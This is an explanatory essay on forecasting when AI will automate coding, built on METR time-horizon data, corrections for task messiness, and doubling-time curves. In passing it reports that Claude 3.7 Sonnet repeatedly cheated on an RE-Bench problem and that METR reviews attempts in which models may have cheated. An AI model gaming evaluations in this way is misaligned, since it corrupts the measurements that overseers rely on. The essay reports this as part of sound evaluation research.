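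To estimate the effect, Kwa and colleagues rated METR's longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes during the work or a mistake is irreversible. The average task had about three, and none had more than eight. Writing a good research paper would involve between 9 and 15. Each additional kind of messiness lowered the agents' success rate by about eight percentage points on tasks of the same length.

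On a success curve with the slope of 0.86 used earlier, a fall from 50% to 42% is equivalent to making the task about 1.5 times as long. Adding six more kinds of messiness, enough to bring an average task up to the low end for a research paper, would be like making it about ten times as long. That estimate extrapolates beyond the data, and METR had picked kinds of messiness that it expected to trouble AI. But agents improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half, so messiness looks more like a fixed handicap than a cause of slower improvement.

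Code can also pass a project's tests without being good enough for the project to accept. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, about the rate expected from its one-hour horizon. The researchers then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and judged that the projects could not have accepted any of them as written, including four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation.

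METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger study. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing who or what had written them. For comparison, they also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so some of the disagreement is ordinary variation between reviewers.

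After METR adjusted for this, the share of the models' changes that maintainers approved was still about 24 percentage points below the share that passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, some broke other parts of the code, and some did not fix the problem. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because they had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

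A result like this is hard to express as a longer horizon. If reviewers always rejected half of the work that passed the tests, they would accept only half the work of an AI that passed every test. Its 80% horizon by the reviewers' standard would be zero, however long its horizon on the benchmark. Multiplying the threshold makes sense only if an AI with a longer horizon also writes more acceptable code. METR's comparison gives some reason to expect this, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

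It is also unclear how much of the maintainers' standard would still matter at a company with an automated coder. Documentation and consistent style help people navigate the code, but such a company would have no engineers left to read it. METR considered the possibility that these practices would matter less but thought it somewhat unlikely, because they become more useful as projects grow, whoever does the work.

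Scoring can also be stricter than real work requires, which would lower the threshold. Lifland thought some of METR's scoring rules were unrealistically strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains one cause of this in benchmarks that borrow their tests from real projects. Programmers wrote those tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well.

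The effect seems small where people have screened the tests. The maintainers in METR's 2026 study reviewed AI changes that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests on 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one issue. Scoring every attempt as either right or wrong has a larger effect. In the 2025 study, the researchers estimated that the code that passed the tests needed 26 minutes of repairs, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole task. A colleague would call that code a useful draft, but it fails if the standard is code that a project can accept unchanged.

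### Tasks an AI can check for itself

The gap between tidy and messy tasks became much more visible in 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt describes software engineering (SWE) projects on which AI does far better than one would expect from METR's suite. These projects, such as writing a faster replacement for an existing program, require no new ideas, and their results are easy to check.

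On such a project, an AI can write its own tests, work until the program passes, add harder tests and start again. It still makes poor decisions, but the tests expose many of them, and it can then try something else. AI companies can also easily train AIs on this kind of work. Greenblatt thinks being able to check its work as it goes helps an AI more than the training does.

Greenblatt estimated that in March 2026 the best public models already had a 50% horizon of a month to several years on these projects, if their budget matched the cost of a human doing the work. Greenblatt expected the 50% horizon to reach years to decades by the end of the year, while the 90% horizon would still be only hours or days.

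Such a large difference between the horizons at two success rates implies a very flat curve. If the 50% horizon is five work years and the 90% horizon is two working days, a logistic curve through those points puts the 80% horizon at only about a month. An AI could therefore complete half of its five-year projects and still fail a requirement to complete one-year projects 80% of the time, even on the tasks that suit it best.

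Greenblatt also tried this on two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work. With an hour or two of human guidance at the start and a few reminders later, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, although the code was low quality. The same setup did much worse on a hard AI research problem where people had already found most of the easy improvements. It made between a few days and a little over a week of progress there, because it was bad at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue.

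Greenblatt estimates that 50% horizons on the easily checked projects are about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, and the true ratio could be well over 100. He had expected a ratio of 4. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons are a half to a third as long as on METR's suite. The same AI might therefore have a horizon 40 to 60 times as long on the easily checked projects as on the company tasks.

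Some AI research work is easy to check, such as writing an optimised version of an experiment from a precise specification or building a well-defined internal tool. Greenblatt thinks most of it is harder to check, because testing an idea takes expensive computing time or the results take judgement to interpret. If an AI finished a five-year project that was easy to check, it would be much too early to declare a five-year threshold met.

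Greenblatt's factor of two or three is far below Lifland's 20, but Greenblatt was comparing 50% horizons on typical tasks. An AI that replaces engineers also has to do the hardest tasks reliably. Naam's comparison of METR's suite with OpenAI's internal data gave a factor of 133 at an 80% success rate.

### Multiplying the corrections

Fairly modest doubts about skill, familiarity and tidiness can combine to make the threshold very uncertain. The ranges below are illustrative and apply to projects that last months.

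| Correction | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best engineers are faster than contractors | 1.5 | 5 | A guess, since METR gives no figure |
| Employees already know the code | 1.2 | 3 | A month or a year of learning on a six-month project |
| Real tasks are messier, after allowing for overly strict scoring | 2 | 10 | Greenblatt's estimate for tasks at AI companies, and METR's messiness ratings |
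| All three multiplied | 3.6 | 150 | |

A six-month real-work requirement becomes 1.8 years with the low values and 75 years with the high ones. The midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale is a correction factor of about 23, close to Lifland's 20. If the real-work requirement could also be anywhere between one week and 12 years, the extremes are just under a month and 1,800 years. An interval like Lifland's therefore doesn't require an extreme assumption about any single correction.

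The extremes exaggerate the uncertainty, because the three corrections are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. If each range is an 80% interval and the errors are independent, the combined correction is between about 8 and 70, and the threshold is between about five months and 340 years. Most of that width comes from not knowing how long the real tasks have to be, so even a perfect measurement of METR's contractors would hardly narrow it.

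The table would look different for short tasks. Familiarity alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the baseliners also spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Both effects fade as tasks get longer. The best engineers' advantage may persist or even grow, because a poor initial design does more harm in a longer project.

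Messiness could shift the conversion in either direction. METR's longer tasks tend to be messier, but Jurkovic found that AI's performance on messy tasks lagged behind its performance on tidy ones by about 15 months for tasks under an hour and only 7 months for longer tasks. Each figure comes from comparing just two models.

### Listing the gaps instead

Lifland gave more weight to benchmarks-and-gaps, the more detailed of the two 2025 models. He thought it more useful to model the differences between a benchmark and real work one by one than to lengthen the required horizon to account for them all. In this model, the forecasters estimate when AI will master a benchmark, list what it would still be unable to do, and estimate how many months of progress it will take to close each gap.

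They use five of RE-Bench's seven problems, leaving out one because an AI could do well by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cheating on it. They count the benchmark as saturated when an AI averages 1.5 on these five, at no more than the cost of human work. That score beats about 95% of the human attempts, and they estimate that the best person would average the same in eight hours. They compare AI with the best people from the start, so they don't need to correct for slow contractors.

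The gaps come next, and each step keeps the previous step's requirements and adds a new one. The table gives the median for each gap in months of AI progress at the 2024 rate, with 80% intervals in brackets. It leaves out the step to superhuman speed and low cost, which the method also adds.

| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | Finish long but tidy projects that change up to 10,000 lines | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
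| Large codebases | Change over 20,000 lines in files with over 500,000 | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Missing feedback | Work from a vague description without ready-made tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
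| Unknowns | Overcome whatever the list has missed | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of medians | | 35.6 | 26.6 | 61.1 |

The sums are only a rough guide because each gap has a small chance of taking very long, which makes the median of the total higher than the sum of the medians. The simulation draws correlated values for the gaps, so if one turns out to be hard, the others probably will too. It then shortens the total to allow for AI speeding up the research along the way. In December 2025, the forecasters reported that a programming error had made this speed-up too large, which shifted the median date by about nine months.

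Some of the estimates include an explanation of how they were derived. For large codebases, Lifland judged that the extra code was equivalent to a fourfold increase in project size, or two doublings. At about three months per doubling, that would take six months. He cut this to three months because he expected the project size AI can handle to double faster when nothing else about the task is getting harder.

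FutureSearch has the shortest estimate for task length but by far the longest for everything else. Without task length, its medians total 48.4 months, compared with 17.6 for Lifland and 10.6 for Jurkovic. So its later forecast, with a median of 2033, doesn't come from doubting that AI will learn to do long, tidy tasks.

Dan Schwarz, one of the FutureSearch forecasters, explained the disagreement in a LessWrong post. For large codebases, Lifland and Jurkovic had extended a trend in how many lines of code AI can handle. FutureSearch thought a 20,000-line change to a huge codebase was a different kind of problem, so the trend might not hold. AI companies might have to generate artificial examples of good changes that large for training, which FutureSearch expected to be slow.

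The biggest disagreement was over missing feedback. On RE-Bench, agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked theirs 3.4 times. Much of the agents' success came from making small adjustments and keeping whatever raised the score, which they can't do without a score. Lifland expected that an AI able to finish very long projects would already have faced missing feedback in parts of them. Schwarz doubted that long tasks would teach an AI so much. If a task takes a person six months, and researchers need about that long to produce a training example or check a result, it is hard to see how they could develop an AI for such tasks in much less than six months.

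Schwarz's argument is strong if AI has to practise on complete six-month tasks, but much weaker if skills from shorter tasks carry over, as they have on METR's suite so far. Among the unknowns, FutureSearch worried most about teamwork. Even on a well-defined project, a group of agents has to choose an approach, divide the work and combine the results.

Converting the gaps into a longer threshold makes the two methods comparable. Lifland and Jurkovic's median doubling time for horizons was 4.5 months. At that pace, Lifland's 17.6 months of gaps beyond task length are equivalent to making the threshold about 15 times as long, not far from the factor of 20 he used in the simpler model. Jurkovic's gaps are equivalent to a factor of 5. FutureSearch's are equivalent to a factor of about 1,700, so a forecaster who shared its doubts but used only a horizon would have to set the threshold at centuries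 of work or more.

A long list of gaps can make guesses look like measurements. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal points out that the forecasters fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores but entered their own saturation dates in the simulation instead of using the curve's result. Even the curve depended on a guess that scores would level off at about 2. If they levelled off at 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5. After saturation, the method runs another horizon calculation and adds the forecasters' guesses for the other gaps, so titotal argues that it inherits the simpler model's problems.

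Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that forecasts like this cannot avoid judgement, but agreed that it might be better to leave RE-Bench out. The criticism of the dates is fair, but the gaps are more useful as a list of what to look for. The forecasters acknowledged that no existing benchmark could test their milestones. A company can still check whether its agents cope with a 500,000-line codebase or a vague request, but it cannot check whether they have a ten-year horizon, because nobody has written the tasks to test it.

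## Checking what measured horizons show in 2026

Throughout 2026, METR measured horizons of hours and days. Counting the doublings between the best of them and a published threshold takes one line of arithmetic:

$$n=\log_2\frac{H_{\text{threshold}}}{H_{\text{measured}}}$$

The measured horizon and the threshold must both be in working hours, for the same kind of task and at the same success rate. The success rate is the easiest to get wrong, because METR's headline figures are 50% horizons, while the forecasters state their thresholds as 80% horizons. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was little more than an hour, almost eight doublings short of Jurkovic's threshold of 250 hours, or a month and a half. Starting from the model's 50% horizon of about 12 hours would make the distance look like only 4.4 doublings.

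Mixing up the kinds of task causes a bigger error. Lifland's 2025 threshold was six months on real work or ten years on METR's suite. Someone who compared a horizon from METR's suite with the six-month figure would understate the remaining gap by 4.3 doublings.

### Running out of long tasks

In January 2026, METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and METR reported much narrower confidence intervals for recent models as a result. But METR had human timings for only five of those 31 tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Across the whole suite, Fithian found that experts had supplied the human time for only 29% of the tasks.

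The new suite did not stay hard for long. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at METR's recent rates.

The interval is also lopsided: the central estimate is 2.3 times the lower end, but the upper end is 5.5 times the central estimate. METR had plenty of shorter tasks that Opus 4.6 could do and very few that were beyond it. Of the 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths of more than eight hours, the model solved four reliably, ten some of the time and five never. METR had to rely on those few tasks to estimate where the model's success rate fell below half.

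More attempts at the same tasks would not have helped much. METR now runs a model six times on each task. Fithian calculates that if the attempts were independent, all of a model's attempts at a task would have the same result about 60% of the time. In METR's data, they have the same result 83% of the time. Six attempts at one task therefore provide much less evidence than single attempts at six different tasks.

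Small decisions in the analysis had also begun to affect measured horizons noticeably. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, and had less effect on older models.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had no published horizon at the time. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to review attempts in which the model may have cheated. METR also doesn't promise to test every important model. The longest horizon on the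 chart can therefore belong to a model that is no longer the best.

The same data do not settle the shape of the trend. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that four reasonable growth curves fit the Time Horizon 1.1 results about equally well but give very different forecasts. The post's title also describes METR's 80% horizons as "an order of magnitude off". An error that large would change the number of doublings needed to reach a given horizon by about 3.3.

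### The November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's first results from a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a 40-hour work week. The length of task that the leading models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

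Faisal doesn't give the success rate for the 40-hour figure, but it is presumably GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon, since that has always been METR's headline measure. A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year, compared with about sevenfold at METR's earlier estimate of 131 days.

The new figure fits the earlier measurements reasonably well. Going from 12 hours to 40 takes 1.7 doublings, and GPT-6 Astra appeared about seven months after Opus 4.6, so each doubling took about four months. This check is rough because METR used different tasks for the two models. The interval for Opus 4.6 also extends to 66 hours, so its true horizon could have been longer than a work week.

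Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. A work week is well above the first forecast's median but well below the second forecast. However, GPT-6 Astra is not the newest model, so the second forecast may still be right.

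METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR based this mainly on a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun and on information from Anthropic, not on a new horizon measurement. METR was uncertain, but thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

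The human times in the November suite are mostly estimates, according to Faisal. Timing one person on each of 60 week-long tasks would take 2,400 hours, nearly as long as all the human attempts for the 2025 paper. Estimating is much faster, but errors in the estimates directly change the measured horizon. If the estimates for long tasks were all double the true times, GPT-6 Astra's true horizon would be half a work week. If the estimates were too high by a larger factor for longer tasks, the trend would also look too steep.

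### Tasks that need judgement

METR also added a few tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newer models are nevertheless better at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR had rated the models' performance "clearly below the bar", but Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". METR's bar is apparently lower than the standard its staff require before using a design, since the two results would otherwise conflict.

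Neither task directly tests for an automated coder, because a model could fail at both and still replace a company's engineers. Scoring a philosophical argument involves no programming, and deciding what an evaluation should measure is largely a matter of research taste, which the coding milestones don't include.

But designing an evaluation partly resembles the coding work that FutureSearch's forecasters expected to be hardest for AI. Suppose a researcher asks an engineer for a tool that shows whether a training run is going wrong. The engineer has no score to improve, and the first version may seem to work for weeks before it misses a problem. To do this job well, an AI has to judge its own work before anyone else can. METR's result suggests that models have not yet gained enough of that ability from practice on week-long tasks with automatic scoring.

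That weakly supports Schwarz's doubt that long tasks would teach an AI to cope without feedback. METR has too few judgement tasks to measure how fast models are improving at them, and the rating for evaluation design rose considerably in one year. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". He expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

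Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar result from Epoch AI, which tested six models on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number that combines many benchmarks. Because Epoch is a research group, this is better evidence about research work than about engineering.

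### Whether every doubling is equally hard

Counting doublings assumes that each one takes about the same amount of progress. Fithian, working with the statistician Drew Nguyen, tested this in October 2026 with a method that examiners use to compare students who answer questions of different difficulty. Each AI has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. In the simpler of their two models, the relation is

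$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta f(\log_2 t)$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $\alpha$ is the AI's ability, $t$ is the human time and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get harder. The function $f$ converts human time into difficulty. METR's method makes $f$ a straight line, so every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian and Nguyen let the data choose any smooth curve that never falls.

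The two statisticians' curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a model needed only a little more ability to make almost four doublings. To check that the curve was not just fitting noise, they left out a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the results on them. Both of their statistical models predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures.

This correction mostly changes horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which belong to older models, and it moves some of them outside METR's original confidence intervals. The leading models of 2026 have horizons far beyond the flat stretch. The statisticians also don't dispute the exponential trend, since their method doesn't use release dates.

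When they plotted ability itself and rescaled it, their estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than their own corrected horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how fast AI ability has grown, even if its labels in minutes and hours are wrong. That is little help to a forecaster waiting for a one-year horizon, because that threshold depends on the labels being right.

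Nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond about 30 hours. If there were another flat stretch like the first between one working day and one working year, about half of the eight doublings in that range would need very little progress. The curve could also become steeper, perhaps because projects of several months require skills that shorter tasks never test. Each doubling would then be harder than the last. Fithian and Nguyen see no reason to assume that new, longer tasks will follow the straight line.

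One reason to expect a flat stretch, according to Cotra, is that people can split up a large project but not an hour of debugging. Few software projects are as hard to divide as a mathematician's year of work on one conjecture. In the extreme case, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others carrying it out.

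Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because it might take two months to divide a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole. An AI dividing the project would then need a horizon of about two months, which is close to Jurkovic's threshold and far below Lifland's.

### Errors in the human times

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler looked at a different weakness. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts at a task as the task's exact length, although that average may come from two or three people. When ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, the confidence intervals on horizons became 14% wider, but the doubling time barely changed.

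The horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, only if METR's baseliners were all faster, or all slower, than typical professionals by as much as individuals differ from each other. Counting the failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, or about half a doubling at most, because tasks on which many people gave up are presumably longer than the times of those who finished suggest.

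Lifland's ten-year threshold already allows for baseliners being slower than the best engineers, so adjusting METR's horizon for that difference before comparing the two would correct for it twice.

METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners, which could bias the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this. If the people who attempted the day-long tasks were twice as fast as those who attempted the 15-minute ones, the slower group would have needed two days for a day-long task, and METR's chart would be missing one doubling of growth between those lengths. Horizons would then have been growing faster than METR reports.

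### The doublings left to each threshold

Comparing GPT-6 Astra with the forecasters' thresholds requires converting its 50% horizon of 40 hours to an 80% horizon. If the 50% horizon is roughly five times the 80% horizon, as was typical of early 2025 models, the result is about eight hours, or one working day. If it is ten times as long, as with Opus 4.6, the result is four hours.

Naam reached similar figures by another route. He converted ECI scores into horizons on METR's scale and compared these with the companies' own records of how well their models do real work. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. According to Faisal, the real-work horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Multiplying gives converted horizons of roughly nine hours for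 OpenAI's models and six for Google's.

Naam's much higher estimate of 26.7 hours is for the best model available on September 1, 2026. Assuming the usual fivefold gap, that model's 50% horizon would be 133 hours, more than three times what METR's update reportedly found for GPT-6 Astra. The figure comes from a conversion, not a test, so it is better treated as an optimistic case.

The table counts the doublings from each starting point to four of the published thresholds, all of them 80% horizons on METR's scale.

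| Threshold | Working hours | From 4 hours | From 8 hours | From 26.7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic, 2025) | 250 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 1 year (Kokotajlo, 2026) | 2,000 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 10 years (Lifland, 2025) | 20,000 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| 125 years (Lifland, since December 2025) | 250,000 | 15.9 | 14.9 | 13.2 |

The best single estimate of the 80% horizon is eight hours. That is five doublings short of the shortest threshold and about 15 short of the longest, which is 125 years. The best 50% horizon has doubled about 16 times since 2019, when GPT-2's was two seconds, so reaching 125 years would take nearly as much growth again.

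Better measurement would not narrow the range much. The highest and lowest starting points in the table differ by 2.7 doublings, and a 2.3-fold error in the human times would add or remove another 1.2. The choice between Jurkovic's threshold and Lifland's changes the number of doublings needed by ten.

Lifland also gave a threshold for real work, six months or 1,000 hours, which can be compared with the companies' records. Reaching it from OpenAI's 16 minutes would take 11.9 doublings, close to the 11.3 needed to go from eight hours to his ten-year benchmark threshold. His guess that horizons on METR's suite would be about 20 times as long as on real work has therefore held up fairly well for current models. But Naam found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If that continues, the 11.9 doublings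 will take considerably longer than the 11.3.

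## Working out how much the threshold changes the forecast date

A count of doublings becomes a date once a forecaster decides how long each doubling will take. If they all take the same time $d$, the wait is

$$T=d\,\log_2\frac{H_{\text{threshold}}}{H_{\text{now}}}$$

Lifland and Jurkovic started their April 2025 forecast from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half (250 working hours) is a thousand times the starting horizon, so reaching it takes about ten doublings, or 45 months. Counting from March 2025, that gives a date of December 2028. Lifland's threshold of ten years takes just over 16 doublings, or 73 months, which gives April 2031. The 125-year threshold he adopted later takes about 20 doublings, or 90 months, which gives September 2032.

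Making the threshold ten times as long adds 3.3 doublings, which is 15 months at this pace, whether the best AI can do 15-minute tasks or 15-hour ones. Lifland's 80% interval for the threshold, one month to 1,200 years, covers almost 14 doublings. At the same pace, the forecast date is more than five years later at the top of that interval than at the bottom.

Yet the threshold hardly affected the two forecasters' published results. Jurkovic's and Lifland's thresholds should put their dates 28 months apart, but both got a median of 2027 from their simpler model, which extends METR's trend. AI sped up research in their simulations, and in many of them the doublings also got faster for another reason.

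### When each doubling is faster than the last

Lifland put a 45% chance on exponential growth, where the doubling time stays constant, and 45% on superexponential growth, where it shrinks. Jurkovic's figures were 50% and 40%. Both left 10% for growth that slows down. In the superexponential case, they made each doubling take 10% less time than the one before, so the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The times form a geometric series, and $n$ doublings take

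$$T_n=\frac{d}{\alpha}\big(1-(1-\alpha)^n\big)=45\,(1-0.9^n)\ \text{months}$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks, here 0.1. As $n$ grows, $0.9^n$ approaches zero, so no threshold takes longer than 45 months. The table gives the wait in months for the forecasters' 10% and, for comparison, for 5% and 15%.

| Threshold | Doublings | Constant | 5% faster each time | 10% faster | 15% faster |
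|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 44.8 | 36.0 | 29.3 | 24.1 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73.3 | 51.0 | 36.9 | 27.9 |
| 125 years | 19.9 | 89.7 | 57.6 | 39.5 | 28.8 |
| Infinite | – | Never | 90 | 45 | 30 |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the gap between the forecast dates for the shortest and longest finite thresholds falls from 45 months to about ten. The last doubling, from 62.5 years to 125, takes less than three weeks. On this curve, a thousandfold error in the threshold moves the forecast date by less than a year.

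The drawback is that another guess, the value of $\alpha$, becomes very important. For a ten-year threshold, changing $\alpha$ from 5% to 15% brings the date forward by 23 months. That is more than twice the effect of lowering the threshold from 125 years to a month and a half with $\alpha$ at the forecasters' own 10%.

### A date built into the curve

The blogger titotal's critique of the 2025 models focuses on this curve. With the forecasters' doubling time, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. An AI that could only do tasks lasting a nanosecond would still pass a trillion-year threshold before the end of 2029. A Reddit user ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that change should delay the forecast by about 13 years. In the simulation, the median moved to 2035, but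 the most likely arrival date was still in 2026.

titotal accepts that a formula can break down eventually and still be a good approximation for a few years. The objection is that the forecasters had not justified this particular curve. There are infinitely many ways to grow faster than exponentially. The forecasters picked one, fixed its rate at 10% without saying why, and in the April version ran every superexponential simulation at exactly that rate.

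Lifland replies that a forecaster who changes the starting horizon should change other assumptions too. He thinks the arguments for superexponential growth are stronger at long horizons, so a forecaster who starts from nanoseconds should give such growth a much lower probability. This answers the nanosecond example but doesn't justify the 10%. Once a simulation is on the curve, the threshold still barely matters.

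Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, following suggestions from Peter Johnson. He made superexponential growth less likely at the start and more likely as the horizon grew, and replaced its fixed rate with an uncertain one, but left the threshold unchanged. In the model that extends METR's trend, his median moved from August 2027 to February 2029. Of those 18 months, about 13 came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, about five from the new schedule of probabilities, and about one from the uncertain rate. titotal, who had written most of the critique before seeing the revision, thought that it met some of the objections but that most still applied.

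### The case for faster doublings

The forecasters mainly argue that each further increase in task length requires fewer new skills. On their curve, the step from one-month projects to two-month ones takes about 37% less time than the step from one-day jobs to two-day ones. titotal doubts that the step between longer projects is easier, even for people. An amateur with tutorials and some copied code might manage a week-long job, while a year-long one may require someone with years of experience. Longer jobs could be even harder for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks.

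Their other argument was that horizons had started growing faster in 2024. This is weak evidence that growth will keep accelerating, because it may have switched from one constant rate to another, or had a single boost from a new training method. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Kokotajlo leaned towards the single boost, although he preferred a superexponential curve on theoretical grounds. Progress on other benchmarks had also sped up, including ones that nobody expects to be superexponential. Companies had also begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and they could not keep increasing that spending at the same pace. He therefore thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. METR's November 2026 results showed no sign of one.

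The forecasters once had a third argument, that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its initial training finished, and Grok 3 after one. titotal showed that this supports the opposite conclusion, because it means the real trend is slower than the release dates suggest. If two models come out 24 months apart, but the first had been ready for seven months and the second for one, the companies finished them 30 months apart. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

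So far, the horizons cannot settle which curve is right. Eighteen months after March 2025, around the time GPT-6 Astra came out, constant doublings would give an 80% horizon of four hours, and the 10% curve would give 7.2 hours. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is probably between four and eight hours, depending on how one converts it from the 50% horizon, so it is consistent with both curves.

The two forecasts should soon be easier to tell apart. For March 2027, they predict task lengths of about 10 hours and 38 hours. For March 2028, they predict 64 hours and five work years. Even rough measurements would be enough to distinguish them by then, if people can still write long enough tasks.

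Constant doublings at the recent pace are a useful baseline for now. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, estimate that the best 50% horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, almost the same as METR's earlier figure. If the 80% horizon was eight hours in September 2026 and doubles at that rate, it will reach a month and a half in June 2028, a year in July 2029, ten years in September 2030 and 125 years in December 2031. For the three thresholds that appear in both calculations, these dates are six to nine months earlier than those calculated from the March 2025 start.

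### Changing one number at a time

None of these calculations accounts for AI speeding up the research that improves it, which can matter more than the threshold. With Lifland's median settings, the April 2025 model put SC in September 2028 if horizon growth was exponential and January 2027 if it was superexponential. Counting only the doublings gives April 2031 and April 2028. The model also added four months for making the AI fast and cheap, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than they release. The assumed research speed-up must therefore have brought the date forward by nearly three years in the exponential case and about a year and a half in the superexponential case.

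Faster research also makes the threshold less important, because the last doublings happen when AI is helping most and so take the least time. Slower growth in computing power makes the threshold more important, and the slowdown is more likely to begin before AI reaches the threshold if the threshold is long.

Lifland tested the effect of the threshold alone in April 2026, when a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked why he and Kokotajlo disagreed. He ran the current model once with all of Kokotajlo's median settings, then replaced two of them with his own.

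| Settings | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| All Kokotajlo's: 4-month doublings, 1-year threshold | June 2028 |
| Doubling time raised to 4.5 months | October 2028 |
| Threshold also raised to 125 years | December 2029 |
| All Lifland's | November 2029 |

Raising the threshold 125-fold adds seven doublings and delays AC by 14 months, or about two months per doubling. The delay would be 31 months if every doubling took 4.5 months, and six months on the 10% curve from 2025. The model's 14-month delay falls between these, as expected if its doublings speed up, but less sharply than that curve's.

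So the threshold accounts for most of the difference between the two forecasters' model runs. Their published medians, mid-2028 and mid-2030, were further apart than the runs because each forecaster also adjusts the result by judgement. Lifland guessed that the biggest difference between their adjustments was intuition. Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents is leading to AC in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland feels it is slower.

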